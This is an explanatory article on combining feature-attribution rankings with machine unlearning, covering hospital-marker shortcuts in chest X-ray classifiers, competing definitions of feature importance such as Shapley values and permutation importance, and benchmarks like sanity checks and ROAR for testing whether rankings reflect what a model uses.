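# Using feature-importance rankings to choose what an image or language model should forget

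## Ranking features and removing one: the idea and the argument behind it

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that some chosen information no longer influences it, without retraining the model from scratch. Feature attribution scores how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. When a model relies on something it shouldn't, an engineer can combine the two techniques by sorting the parts of the input by score into a feature-importance ranking, finding the unwanted feature near the top, and making the model forget it. This approach is appealing because the ranking identifies what to remove and unlearning provides a way to remove it. Whether it improves the model depends on several unstated assumptions.

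### Models and their features

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for each of its labels, such as "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". A common design for X-rays is the convolutional neural network, which passes small filters over the picture in many successive layers. The network's behaviour depends on its parameters, often millions of numbers, which training adjusts step by step to reduce the error on a large set of labelled examples. No one writes a rule for recognising pneumonia, so training favours anything in the pixels that helps predict the label, whether a cloudy patch of lung or a smudge on the detector.

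A language model does something similar with text. It predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Nobody has to label the training data, because the text already contains the labels. As Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, the preceding tokens are the model's features and the token that follows is its label. A credit card number in an old email can therefore enter the model both as context and as something to predict, and removing it means correcting both.

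A feature is any property of the input that a model can use. It can be a column in a table, such as income, a region of a picture, or a token in a text. It can also be a concept, such as "taken at hospital A", which has no column or fixed patch of pixels. *Don't Forget Too Much* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes visual features with a definite shape, like a pointed nose, from attributes without an outline, like youth.

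Some researchers also look for features inside the network. Each layer turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations. A direction in the space of those lists, along which some numbers rise together while others fall, may track a concept. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) took a similar approach for one of their simpler models. They used the 1,024 activations of a network's second-to-last layer as the features, reasoning that a single pixel has no stable meaning from one X-ray to the next.

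### From deleting records to deleting features

Unlearning began with requests to delete data. *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015), which introduced the term, describes a lab member who lent his laptop to a friend. The friend searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and news about the show began arriving on the owner's phone. It kept arriving after he deleted the search from his history, because the system still had what it had derived from that search.

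European law gave such complaints some legal backing. Article 17 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), entitles people to have their personal data erased on certain grounds, such as when they withdraw the consent that the processing was based on. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026) says this is one of the data rights people exercise most often. Article 17 does not mention trained models, but Warnecke and colleagues interpret the GDPR as covering data derived from the original, including models. Much of the early work on unlearning starts from a similar interpretation.

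A deletion request covers specific records, such as one person's photographs or messages. The standard formulation, which Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025) sets out in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, splits the training data into a forget set, whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, on which the model should still perform well. The ideal is a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on the forget set, so the natural benchmark is a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Retraining this way would also solve the problem, but it can be slow. Cao and Yang mention a malware detector that took over a day to retrain after the deletion of one bad sample. The operator may also no longer have the original data, since privacy rules limit how long anyone can store it.

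Unwanted information is sometimes a feature shared by many records. Warnecke and colleagues picture the training data as a grid, with one example in each column and one feature in each row, so deleting a record removes a column and unlearning a feature removes a row. They argue for unlearning features with the example of a celebrity's home address that has leaked into thousands of social media posts. An operator could delete all of those posts, but this would also discard everything else in them, and with so many records to process, unlearning would no longer save computation over retraining. A feature like skin colour is harder still to remove this way, because it appears in every photograph of a face and the forget set would have to be the whole dataset.

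The address illustrates the first motive for feature unlearning, privacy. The second is bias. Xu and colleagues propose unlearning attributes such as gender or skin colour when a model's decisions depend on them but the task doesn't. The third is shortcuts, features that predict the label in the training data but are irrelevant to the task. A model that uses a shortcut can score well on data from the same source as its training data, then fail on data from elsewhere, where the feature no longer predicts the label. Rankings are most useful for finding shortcuts because developers may not know that their model has one, whereas someone who asks for the deletion of an address already knows what it is.

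### The hospital marker in the X-ray

Technicians taking chest X-rays, for example, often place a small metal token in the corner of the image to mark the left or right side of the body, and these tokens differ from hospital to hospital. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained classifiers on pooled X-rays from two American institutions: Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of the images were labeled as pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center, where 1.2% were. Because these rates are so different, a model can predict pneumonia fairly well just by identifying which hospital an image came from.

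The network that Zech and colleagues found to pick out the token was a separate one, trained to identify the hospital. That a pneumonia classifier can use the same cue is an inference, though a reasonable one. In a simplified example where it does, hospital A has many pneumonia patients, hospital B has few, and each uses its own style of token. A classifier trained on images from both raises its estimate of pneumonia whenever an image contains A's token. Its estimates are then less accurate at a third hospital, which has a different style of token and a different mix of patients.

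Deleting records is a poor remedy because the marker is on all of hospital A's images. Judging by the figures for the two real institutions, deleting those images would remove more than 90% of the pneumonia cases. A better remedy would remove the marker while keeping the images.

The first step is to find it. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) describe a way to turn attributions into a ranking of regions in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*. Applied to the pneumonia classifier, it would go like this:

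1. Run an attribution method on each test image, which gives every pixel a score for its contribution to the prediction. (What "contribution" means depends on the method.)
2. Cut the image into blocks. An X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels divides into a grid of 49 blocks, each 32 pixels wide.
3. Average the scores within each block and rank the blocks of that image, with 1 for the most important and 49 for the least.
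4. Take each block's median rank over all the test images, and order the blocks by it.

Suppose the top-left corner ranks 1st, 3rd, 2nd, 1st and 40th on five images, the last of which has no marker there. Its median rank is 2, so it still lands near the top of the list for the whole dataset. But if the technicians placed the marker in the left corner on some days and the right corner on others, neither block might stand out by median rank, even though the classifier used the marker every time.

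Now an engineer looks at the list, sees a corner with no lung in it ranking above most of the chest, and decides that the classifier should forget it. Painting over the corner of each new X-ray would hide the marker, but the model would keep its association between marker and disease, ready for the first image that somebody forgot to paint. Unlearning changes the parameters instead. In the approach of Warnecke and colleagues, each affected training example *z* gets a corrected copy *z′*, which in this case is the same X-ray with the same label and a blank corner. Their simplest update then computes new parameters from the old ones, θ:

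θ_new = θ − τ · [ Σ ∇ℓ(z′, θ) − Σ ∇ℓ(z, θ) ]

Here ℓ is the loss, the model's error on an example, and its gradient ∇ℓ is the direction of parameter change that raises the loss fastest. The update thus moves the model towards fitting the blanked images and away from fitting the originals. Where an image and its blanked copy would change the parameters in the same way, the two terms cancel, leaving mainly the change due to the corner. The constant τ sets the step size and has to be tuned, because too small a step leaves the marker's influence in place and too large a step damages the rest of the model.

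### Five premises

The engineer has reasoned from "this region ranks high" to "making the model forget it will fix the problem". That inference needs all of the following:

1. The ranking is accurate, in that the features near the top are the ones the model relies on.
2. Someone can tell the unwanted features near the top from the ones that the task needs.
3. The unlearning procedure removes the target and little else.
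4. Afterwards, the target's influence on predictions is gone.
5. Whatever the model relies on instead is no worse.

If each of the five premises held nine times in ten, independently of the others, all five would hold at once only about six times in ten.

Different attribution formulas can rank the same regions differently. If the chosen method gave high scores to any bright object with sharp edges, the metal token would top the list whether or not the classifier used it, and the engineer could waste effort removing a feature the classifier never used. The ranking itself includes no test of whether the classifier uses a region, so the engineer has to check that with a separate experiment on the model. For example, DeGrave and colleagues, working on COVID-19 classifiers, swapped the markers between positive and negative X-rays and compared the change in output with the change after swapping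 random patches of the same size.

Even if the ranking is accurate, the lungs will probably be near the top along with the metal token, since both help to predict the label. The scores don't distinguish between them, so the engineer needs outside knowledge to decide which is the shortcut. This is easy for a metal token. Zech and colleagues raise the harder case of the portable scanner, which hospitals use for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department. A classifier could learn that portable images more often show pneumonia, which might hold in many hospitals but gives a doctor no information about a particular patient's lungs. People could reasonably disagree about whether this is a shortcut. Some other cues can't be identified by inspection. Achara and colleagues note that networks can predict a patient's sex from a brain scan, while clinicians generally can't point to what reveals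 it.

The third premise concerns damage to other features. A block in the corner of a chest X-ray may contain part of a shoulder as well as the token, so blanking the block removes both. Similarly, the network parameters that respond to the token may also respond to other small bright shapes, including some that a radiologist would care about. Xu and colleagues list this among the main difficulties of feature unlearning in images, because one picture holds many tightly interwoven features and removing one without disturbing others is hard.

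Even a clean removal may not end the target feature's influence, because other features, called proxies, can stand in for it. Any effect the target still has, directly or through proxies, is its residual influence. Mazhar and Galhotra (2025) give an example from lending in *CAFÉ*. A bank bars its default-risk model from using an applicant's precise location and unlearns that column. The model also uses commute distance, which the bank computes from location and workplace. When an applicant moves house, the commute distance changes, and so does the predicted risk, even though an attribution method would now give location a score of zero.

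Hospital A's marker could have similar proxies, such as the contrast settings of A's scanner. The classifier could then lose the marker but still detect the concept "taken at hospital A", which is what made the marker harmful. Whether the removal failed depends on which of the two the engineer meant to remove. A ranking of regions makes them easy to confuse because it lists patches of the image, while the problem is a concept.

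The last premise is easy to overlook because the word "forgetting" doesn't suggest that a classifier might also learn something new. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) argues that a model retrained without the deleted records can come to use features that the original never learned. Something similar could happen after a feature is removed. The marker helped the classifier predict labels in the training data, so any further training will push the classifier to replace it with whatever else predicts the label. That might be the lungs, as everyone hopes, or the signs of a portable scanner. If it is the scanner, the classifier would have forgotten hospital A completely, proxies included, but would still be diagnosing pneumonia from something other than the patient's lungs, and the new cue would be harder to spot than a piece of metal in the corner.

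## What it means for a feature to be important

The first of the five premises is that the features near the top of a ranking are the ones the model relies on. Checking this requires a definition of "relies on". A classifier might rely on a hospital marker in the sense that its output changes when the marker changes, that it is less accurate without the marker, or that the marker holds information found nowhere else in the image. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) sorts definitions of importance by what must be true of a feature for its importance to be zero. This is useful because a feature with no importance by one definition can be at the top of the ranking by another.

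In the formulas below, *f*(*x*) is the number to be explained, such as a classifier's score for pneumonia, and *x*₁ to *x*_d are the features of the input. Several methods also need a baseline *x′*, a reference input that represents the absence of features, such as an all-black image.

### Scores from inside the network

The simplest score is gradient saliency, the steepness of the model's output with respect to one feature:

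saliency_j(x) = | ∂f(x) / ∂x_j |

Saliency measures how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in a feature, which can be very different from the feature's overall effect. For example, if *f*(*x*) = min(*x*, 1), the output rises with *x* until *x* reaches 1, then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the saliency is zero, even though the output would drop from 1 to 0 if *x* were 0. Real networks level off in the same way. Raskutti and colleagues computed saliency for ten images of a handwritten zero, and in the images that the classifier recognised most confidently, nearly every pixel had a saliency close to zero.

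Integrated gradients get around this by adding up the slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the input:

IG_j(x) = (x_j − x′_j) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_j dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half. The score is therefore 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole change in the output. With several features, the scores add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*), so each score is one feature's share of the difference between this prediction and the baseline's.

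Each feature's share of the credit depends on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example of *f* = *x*₁ · *x*₂ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each feature gets ½. With the baseline (1, 0), *x*₂ gets 1 and *x*₁ gets 0, since only *x*₂ differs from its baseline value. For the same reason, a black pixel always scores zero against an all-black baseline, no matter how much the model relies on it being black.

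Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output. It treats *f*(*x*) as an amount of "relevance" and passes it down one layer at a time, with each unit dividing what it has among the units that feed into it. In the basic rule, a unit *i* with activation *a*_i receives

R_i = Σ_j [ a_i w_ij / Σ_k a_k w_kj ] · R_j

where *w*_ij is the weight of its connection to unit *j* in the layer above. If unit *j* holds 6 units of relevance and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1 to its activation, they receive 4 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the scores of the input features add up to the output.

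LRP scores depend on the steps a network takes to compute its output, so two networks that compute the same function can give the same features different scores. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives an example of this problem for Deep SHAP, another method that works layer by layer. The function is the product *x*₁ · *x*₂ · *x*₃, with all three features equal to 1 and a baseline of zeros. The scores are ¼, ¼ and ½ if the network multiplies the first two features first, and ½, ¼ and ¼ if it multiplies the last two first.

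### Scores from removing features

Occlusion treats the model as a black box. It covers one feature, by setting it to its baseline value, and records how far the output falls:

occlusion_j(x) = f(x) − f(x with x_j replaced by x′_j)

This method is easy to understand, but it removes only one feature at a time. If *f* = max(*x*₁, *x*₂) and both features are 1, covering either one changes nothing, so both score zero. Yet covering both would take the output from 1 to 0. If *f* = *x*₁ · *x*₂ with the same inputs, covering either one takes the output to 0, so each gets credit for the entire output.

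The Shapley value deals with both cases by considering every combination of present and absent features. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the winnings of a team among its members. Here the features are the team:

φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets *S* of features that leave out *j*, and *v*(*S*) is the output when only the features in *S* are present. The formula gives the average change in the output when *j* is added, taken over all orders in which the features can be added one at a time. The feature added first accounts for the whole change for the maximum, and the feature added last does for the product, so each feature gets ½ on average in both cases.

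Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee built their widely used method SHAP on this formula in 2017. Computing it exactly requires evaluating *v* for all 2^d sets of features, which is more than 560 trillion sets for the 49 blocks of an X-ray. KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version, therefore evaluates only a sample of the sets and estimates the scores by regression. TreeSHAP, a version for models made of decision trees, computes exact values quickly.

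The formula leaves open what the output is "when only the features in *S* are present", since most models can't run with part of their input missing. Something has to fill the gaps. SHAP averages the model's output over many possible fillings, and there are two main ways to choose them:

- **Interventional:** v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]. The missing features take values from randomly chosen examples in the dataset, whatever the values of the known features.
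- **Conditional:** v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]. The missing features take values only from examples that match the known features.

If all the features are independent of each other, the two give the same scores. Otherwise their scores can differ greatly, as the two-copies example will show.

### Scores for a whole dataset

All of these methods score features for a single input. An engineer deciding what a model should forget needs a ranking for the whole dataset, and can get one by measuring each feature's effect on accuracy directly.

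Permutation importance, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, shuffles one feature's values among the examples and measures how much the model's error grows. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, write it as

VI_j = Σ_i [ L(y_i, f(x_i with x_j shuffled)) − L(y_i, f(x_i)) ]

where *L* is the loss and *y*_i the correct label of example *i*. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, divide the two losses instead of subtracting them and call the result "model reliance". A value of 2 means that shuffling the feature doubles the error, and a value of 1 means that it makes no difference. Since both versions use the correct labels, a feature can move predictions around a good deal and still score low, if the movements don't help accuracy.

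A more drastic test is to delete the feature from the data, train again from scratch, and compare the errors:

Δ_j = R*₋j − R*

Here *R\** is the lowest error that the chosen type of model can reach with all the features, and *R\**₋j is the lowest it can reach without feature *j*. This measures whether the feature holds useful information that the others lack. It describes the data and the type of model, and has little to do with the parameters of the engineer's existing model. It also takes a lot of computation. Recommendation systems can have thousands of features, and removing one can change the importance of the rest, so a ranking may be out of date after the first deletion (Huang, 2025). Huang's alternative, *ShuffleGate*, mixes each feature with a shuffled copy of itself, in proportions learned during training. If the learned mix is mostly the shuffled copy, the feature is a candidate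 for removal.

The other way to rank features across a dataset is to combine their scores from many single inputs, and the method of combining them can change the order. Here are invented scores for three features of five X-rays. The marker raises the estimate of pneumonia on images from hospital A and lowers it on images from hospital B. A printed note appears on only two images.

| Feature | Scores on the five images | Mean | Mean absolute value | Median rank |
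|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | +2, +2, +2, +2, +2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Marker | +3, −3, +3, −3, +3 | 0.6 | 3 | 1 |
| Printed note | 0, 0, 0, +9, −9 | 0 | 3.6 | 3 |

Each way of combining the scores ranks a different feature first. The mean favours the lung because the marker's positive and negative scores mostly cancel, so an engineer who used it could conclude that nothing was wrong with the classifier. The mean absolute value ignores the signs, but it ranks the printed note first because of extreme scores on just two images. The median rank, which compares the sizes of the scores within each image, favours the marker because the marker matters a fair amount in every image. This method would miss a shortcut that was decisive on a minority of images. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, ranked genes by mean absolute value, whereas Achara and colleagues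 ranked blocks of pixels by median rank.

Cancellation can also happen within the score for a single input. Raskutti and colleagues point out that integrated gradients add positive and negative slopes along the line, and that Shapley values average over sets in which a feature may push the output in opposite directions. A feature the model ignores has an integrated gradient of zero, but so can a feature the model uses.

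### A feature and its exact copy

The definitions can disagree with as few as two features. Let *x*₁ be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let *x*₂ and the correct label always equal *x*₁. The trained model is *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁, which is always right and never uses *x*₂.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, work out both kinds of Shapley value for this model. At the input (1, 1) the prediction is 1, and the average prediction over the dataset is ½, so there is ½ to divide between the features. With neither feature known, *v* is ½. With *x*₁ known, or both, it is 1. The two kinds differ only when *x*₂ alone is known:

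- The interventional version draws *x*₁ at random, ignoring the fact that *x*₂ is 1, so *v* stays at ½. Learning *x*₁ then raises the output by ½ whether it arrives first or second, and learning *x*₂ never raises it. The scores are ½ and 0.
- The conditional version uses only examples in which *x*₂ is 1. In all of those *x*₁ is 1 as well, so *v* is 1. Whichever feature arrives first raises the output by ½ and the other adds nothing. The scores are ¼ and ¼.

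In a permutation importance test on a large dataset, shuffling *x*₁ makes the model wrong about half the time, while shuffling *x*₂ has no effect. Retraining without either feature alone doesn't reduce accuracy, because the new model can use the other. If both were deleted, the new model could only guess.

| Definition | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, LRP and occlusion, with a baseline of (0, 0) where one is needed | 1 | 0 |
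| Interventional Shapley value | ½ | 0 |
| Conditional Shapley value | ¼ | ¼ |
| Permutation importance (rise in error rate) | ½ | 0 |
| Retraining without the feature (rise in error rate) | 0 | 0 |

*x*₁ is the most important feature under most of these definitions. It ties with *x*₂ under one, and neither matters under the last. All of the numbers are correct, but they measure different things: which input this model uses, which inputs are informative about its output, and which input is necessary for the task. "Most important" has no meaning until someone specifies which of these they mean.

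The choice also determines whether the ranking would stay the same if the model were retrained. The models *f* = *x*₂ and *f* = ½*x*₁ + ½*x*₂ would make the same predictions on this data, so the data give no reason to prefer one. Fisher and colleagues argue that it is common in practice for many equally accurate models to rely on different features. If training had produced *f* = *x*₂, the two features would have swapped interventional and permutation scores, while their conditional and retraining scores would have stayed as they are in the table.

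### The dispute over missing features

Researchers have argued about the two kinds of Shapley value since 2019, largely over whether *x*₂ deserves any credit. Janzing and colleagues say it doesn't, because the thing to be explained is a computer program whose inputs cause its output, regardless of what causes what in the outside world. To find an input's effect, they set it to a value and let the other inputs vary as they usually do, which is the interventional calculation. Conditioning on *x*₂ = 1 instead brings in information about *x*₁, so *x*₂ gets credit for *x*₁'s effect.

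Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version but used the interventional one as an approximation because it was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation was right, and they wrote partly to discourage others from "improving" it. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, list which software computes which version. KernelSHAP is interventional in practice and TreeSHAP has a form of each, so a ranking labelled "SHAP" could use either version.

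Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem beyond toy models, in a linear model they trained to predict the progression of diabetes. The model used only three of its ten features, but the conditional calculation also gave credit to the other seven. They point out that a fairness auditor could wrongly conclude that the model used a forbidden feature. They also found that the conditional scores were fragile. After they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, no two patients shared exactly the same value of any feature. Any single value then identified the patient, so all the features got equal scores.

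Kumar and colleagues add that conditional scores depend on which features the analyst chooses to list. For example, if *f* = *A* · *B*, where *A* and *B* are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, both features score ⅜ at the input (1, 1). If the analyst also lists a third feature *C* that is always a copy of *B*, their formulas give *A* a score of 5⁄12, and *B* and *C* ⅙ each. The predictions haven't changed, but *A* now scores more than twice as much as *B*.

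The main objection to interventional scores is that they test the model on inputs that could never occur. In the two-copies example, the calculation includes the input (0, 1), which isn't in the data. Hooker and Mentch make this objection to permutation importance, using the example of a medical model with features for sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy feature produces pregnant men about as often as pregnant women. Nothing in training determined what the model should do with these impossible inputs, so its response is close to arbitrary.

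One simulation tested how correlation between features affects permutation rankings, using data from a known formula with ten features. When all the features were independent, the rankings for random forests and neural networks matched the formula. When two features were strongly correlated, the rankings for both kinds of model placed that pair above three others with exactly the same true weight, and often above one with a larger weight. The rankings for linear models stayed in the right order. In a sense, the permutation scores described the forests and networks accurately, but they partly reflected how those models behaved in regions with almost no data.

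Crediting a feature that the model doesn't read can also be useful. Suppose a lender leaves race out of its model but includes neighbourhood, which predicts race. Interventional scores for race are zero by definition. Conditional scores give race some credit, which Kumar and colleagues note is an advantage if the aim is to detect indirect influence. Chen and colleagues showed how a feature can receive such credit using a model that predicted deaths among some 25,000 Americans from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index wasn't in the model, but it received conditional credit because it is correlated with features that were.

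Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice between interventional and conditional rankings depends on whether the scores should be "true to the model" or "true to the data". To test the first aim, they set loan applicants' highest-ranked features to the average value, and the model's predicted risk of default fell much further with interventional rankings. To test the second, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and conditional rankings recovered more of the 40.

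The loan test is weaker evidence than it looks because the model was linear. In a linear model, the interventional score of a feature is β_j(*x*_j − μ_j), its weight times its distance from the average. This is also exactly how much the output changes when an applicant's value for that feature is moved to the average, so the interventional ranking was almost certain to do better. The gene test is more informative, though the same paper also reports that a different kind of linear model, which spreads its weights over correlated genes, made interventional scores respect the correlations better.

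Kumar and colleagues call the choice a "catch-22", and some researchers have tried to escape it by adding knowledge of cause and effect. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) separates a feature's direct effect on the prediction from its effect through other features. *cc-Shapley* (2026) intervenes on the surrounding features instead of conditioning on them, to avoid spurious associations. Both need a causal account of how the features are related, which nobody has for the regions of an X-ray. Ease of understanding may favor a different choice. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), the version that analysts rated clearest treats every missing feature as independent of all the others, which produces even more impossible inputs than the usual interventional method.

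Chen and colleagues' position seems right for unlearning, and it means that an engineer may need both kinds of score. Interventional scores are better for identifying which inputs the model uses, and therefore where an unlearning procedure should act, but they are poor evidence of whether the information is gone. In Mazhar and Galhotra's lending example, an interventional score would miss location's connection to the prediction through commute distance, which a conditional score could still detect.

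### Words, tokens and long texts

Most of these definitions carry over to text, with words or tokens as the features, but each needs extra decisions. Modern language models are transformers, networks whose "attention" layers combine information from different positions in the text. A transformer first converts each token into a list of numbers. A gradient method produces a score for each number, so the analyst has to merge these into one score per token, either by adding them up or by taking their overall size. LRP needs additional rules because an attention layer multiplies together quantities that both depend on the input, and the basic rule only covers sums with fixed weights. If the model writes text instead of choosing a label, the analyst also has to decide what *f* is. A natural choice is the log-probability of one particular next token, so each token of an answer has its own ranking.

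Absence is harder to define for words than for pixels. *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) replaces a missing word with a special mask token. One could also delete the word, and Sarpong and Commey mention using a paraphrase of the sentence as the baseline. These choices can give different scores because a sentence with a missing word may be unlike anything the model saw in training, so the objection about impossible inputs applies to text too.

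The other difficulty is length. A 20-word text already has about a million subsets of words, which Sarpong and Commey put near the limit for computing exact Shapley values. Sampling helps, but Wang and Jia note that the usual methods can still require running the model on over 1,000 altered copies of a single input. An analyst can reduce the number of features by scoring sentences or paragraphs instead of words, but then won't know which word in a high-scoring sentence mattered.

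Wang and Jia found a shortcut for one type of system, which classifies many copies of a text with random words masked and takes a majority vote. Developers use such systems to defend language models against prompts designed to get around their safety training. Explaining one in the usual way could take 1,000 × 1,000 runs, since each altered copy of the text needs a vote of its own. Their method reuses the votes that the system has already cast:

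score of word i = (1/d) · P(a copy gets the winning label, given that it contains word i)

If a word is visible in 200 of the copies and 180 of those get the winning label, its score is 0.9/*d*, where *d* is the number of words. Computing the scores adds about 0.03 seconds, and the paper shows that they put the words in the same order as Shapley values computed for the voting system, which is enough for a ranking. The method doesn't help with an ordinary language model, which has no votes to reuse.

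Permutation importance ranks features across a dataset by shuffling one column of a table at a time, but text has no such columns. The fifth word of one email has nothing to do with the fifth word of another, so a dataset ranking for text has to pool the scores of the same word, or the same kind of information, wherever it occurs. Adding the scores favours common words, and averaging them favours rare ones. A private address that appears in a handful of documents could therefore rank near the top by average score and far down by total.

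## When a ranking misreports what the model uses

A definition of importance specifies what a score should measure, but the top-ranked features still may not be the ones the model relies on. This is hard to check because nobody has a list of the features a neural network really uses. Researchers have therefore tested rankings indirectly. They have destroyed what a model learned to see whether the importance scores change, deleted the top-ranked features and retrained the model, and planted shortcuts in the training data so that they knew in advance which features the model would use. Several popular methods did badly in the early tests, but some of the tests turned out to be flawed themselves.

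### Scrambling the weights

Researchers usually display the attributions for an image as a saliency map, in which brighter pixels have higher scores. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that if a map depends on what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is removed. In one test they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the map at each stage with the original. In another they shuffled the training labels, trained a new network on them until it had memorised more than 95%, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

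Gradient saliency passed the test, as did Grad-CAM, which scores coarse regions using the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. This method computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, which produces cleaner pictures. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks the outlines in a picture and needs no training. A ranking based on guided backpropagation could therefore put a metal token near the top for any X-ray classifier, even an untrained one.

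For integrated gradients, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the scores. With signs, the order of the pixels lost almost all correlation with the original order as soon as the researchers randomized the top layers. Without signs, the order stayed similar, and the shape of a bird was still visible in the map after they had randomized several blocks of layers. This is likely because the formula multiplies the slopes by each pixel's distance from the baseline. With a black baseline, bright pixels tend to get large positive or negative scores whatever the weights are. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also traced the effect to this multiplication, and found that conclusions from images don't carry over directly to text. Dataset rankings by mean absolute value also discard the signs, so they may have the same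 problem.

One response was to repair the methods. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) got two of them, including LRP, to pass the checks by using the gradients for all the labels instead of only the predicted one. The labels then compete for each pixel, and the method sets the scores of irrelevant pixels to zero.

Another response was to question the test. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) pointed out that a picture from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, contains only a digit. A random network may respond mainly to that digit, which is also what a correct map for a trained network should highlight, so the two maps can match even if the method is sound. They built tasks where a correct map for the trained network should differ from the random network's map. In one, each picture contained a digit and sometimes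 an added shape, and they trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the shape. In another, they paired photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the correct object, and its maps differed from those of a random network.

A chest X-ray with a marker in the corner is closer to these composite pictures than to a lone digit, so guided backpropagation may be more useful for finding markers than the 2018 results implied. Yona and Greenfeld still accept that a useful map has to depend on the model. They object that, with carefully chosen tasks, both of the methods they tried pass, so the test is too weak to distinguish between them. A program that printed new random noise for every network would also pass.

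### Removing the top-ranked pixels

A more demanding test is to remove the features that a method ranks highest and measure how much the model's performance drops. A large drop presumably means the ranking was good. But an image full of blanked pixels is unlike anything in the training data, and that alone can ruin the predictions. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They blanked a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and the accuracy of a standard network fell from 76.68% to about 0.5%. A new network trained on images blanked the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still in the images and the original network couldn't use it.

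Their benchmark, ROAR (for "remove and retrain"), therefore retrains every time. It ranks the pixels of each training and test image, replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, trains five new networks from scratch, and records their accuracy. A lower accuracy means that the ranking found pixels with more of the useful information. The controls were a random ranking and an edge filter, neither of which uses the model. These are the accuracies after removal of the top 90% in three collections of photographs:

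| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap (birds) | Food-101 (dishes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.7% | 66.7% | 84.5% |
| Random | 63.5% | 38.1% | 68.4% |
| Edge filter | 65.9% | 44.3% | 69.6% |
| Gradient | 66.8% | 56.1% | 78.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% | 60.3% | 80.9% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% | 59.8% | 75.7% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (gradient) | 11.1% | 12.4% | 8.3% |

The three basic methods did worse than a random ranking, again partly because of the sign of the scores. Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels from the most positive score to the most negative, so pixels that counted strongly against a label came last. When they squared the scores before ranking, so that only size mattered, the same methods did slightly better than the random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squared scores from 15 noisy copies of the image, improved the results greatly, but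 averaging without squaring didn't help.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; revised version presented at a 2026 workshop) found a flaw in the ROAR benchmark, whose results had for a few years seemed to clearly favour SmoothGrad-Squared and its close relative VarGrad. The paper compared two ways of removing pixels at random from photographs of birds. The retrained network scored 61.95% when 90% of the pixels were removed one by one, but 5.33% when a single random rectangle covered 90% of the image. Neither method uses any information about the model, yet ROAR would rate the rectangle as a far better explanation. The rectangle hides whole parts of the bird, whereas scattered gaps leave neighbouring pixels from which a network can work out what is missing.

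ROAR should therefore favour any method whose top-ranked pixels form clumps. Song and colleagues tested this by blurring the maps before ranking the pixels. A blur uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model (a consequence of the data processing inequality). Yet a standard blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved 78 of 81 scores on ROAD, a later version of the benchmark designed to remove other distortions. They also give a small example in which an input has two features, each the result of a coin flip, and the label equals the first. A map that always ranks the first feature highest gets the best possible score, even if it does so for every model, including those that use only the second feature, and so carries no information about the model.

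Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared tends to remove whole objects, while the basic methods remove scattered pixels. Some of its advantage in the table may therefore come from the shape of its maps. It is unclear how much, since smoothness alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy across the maps that Song and colleagues tested without blurring.

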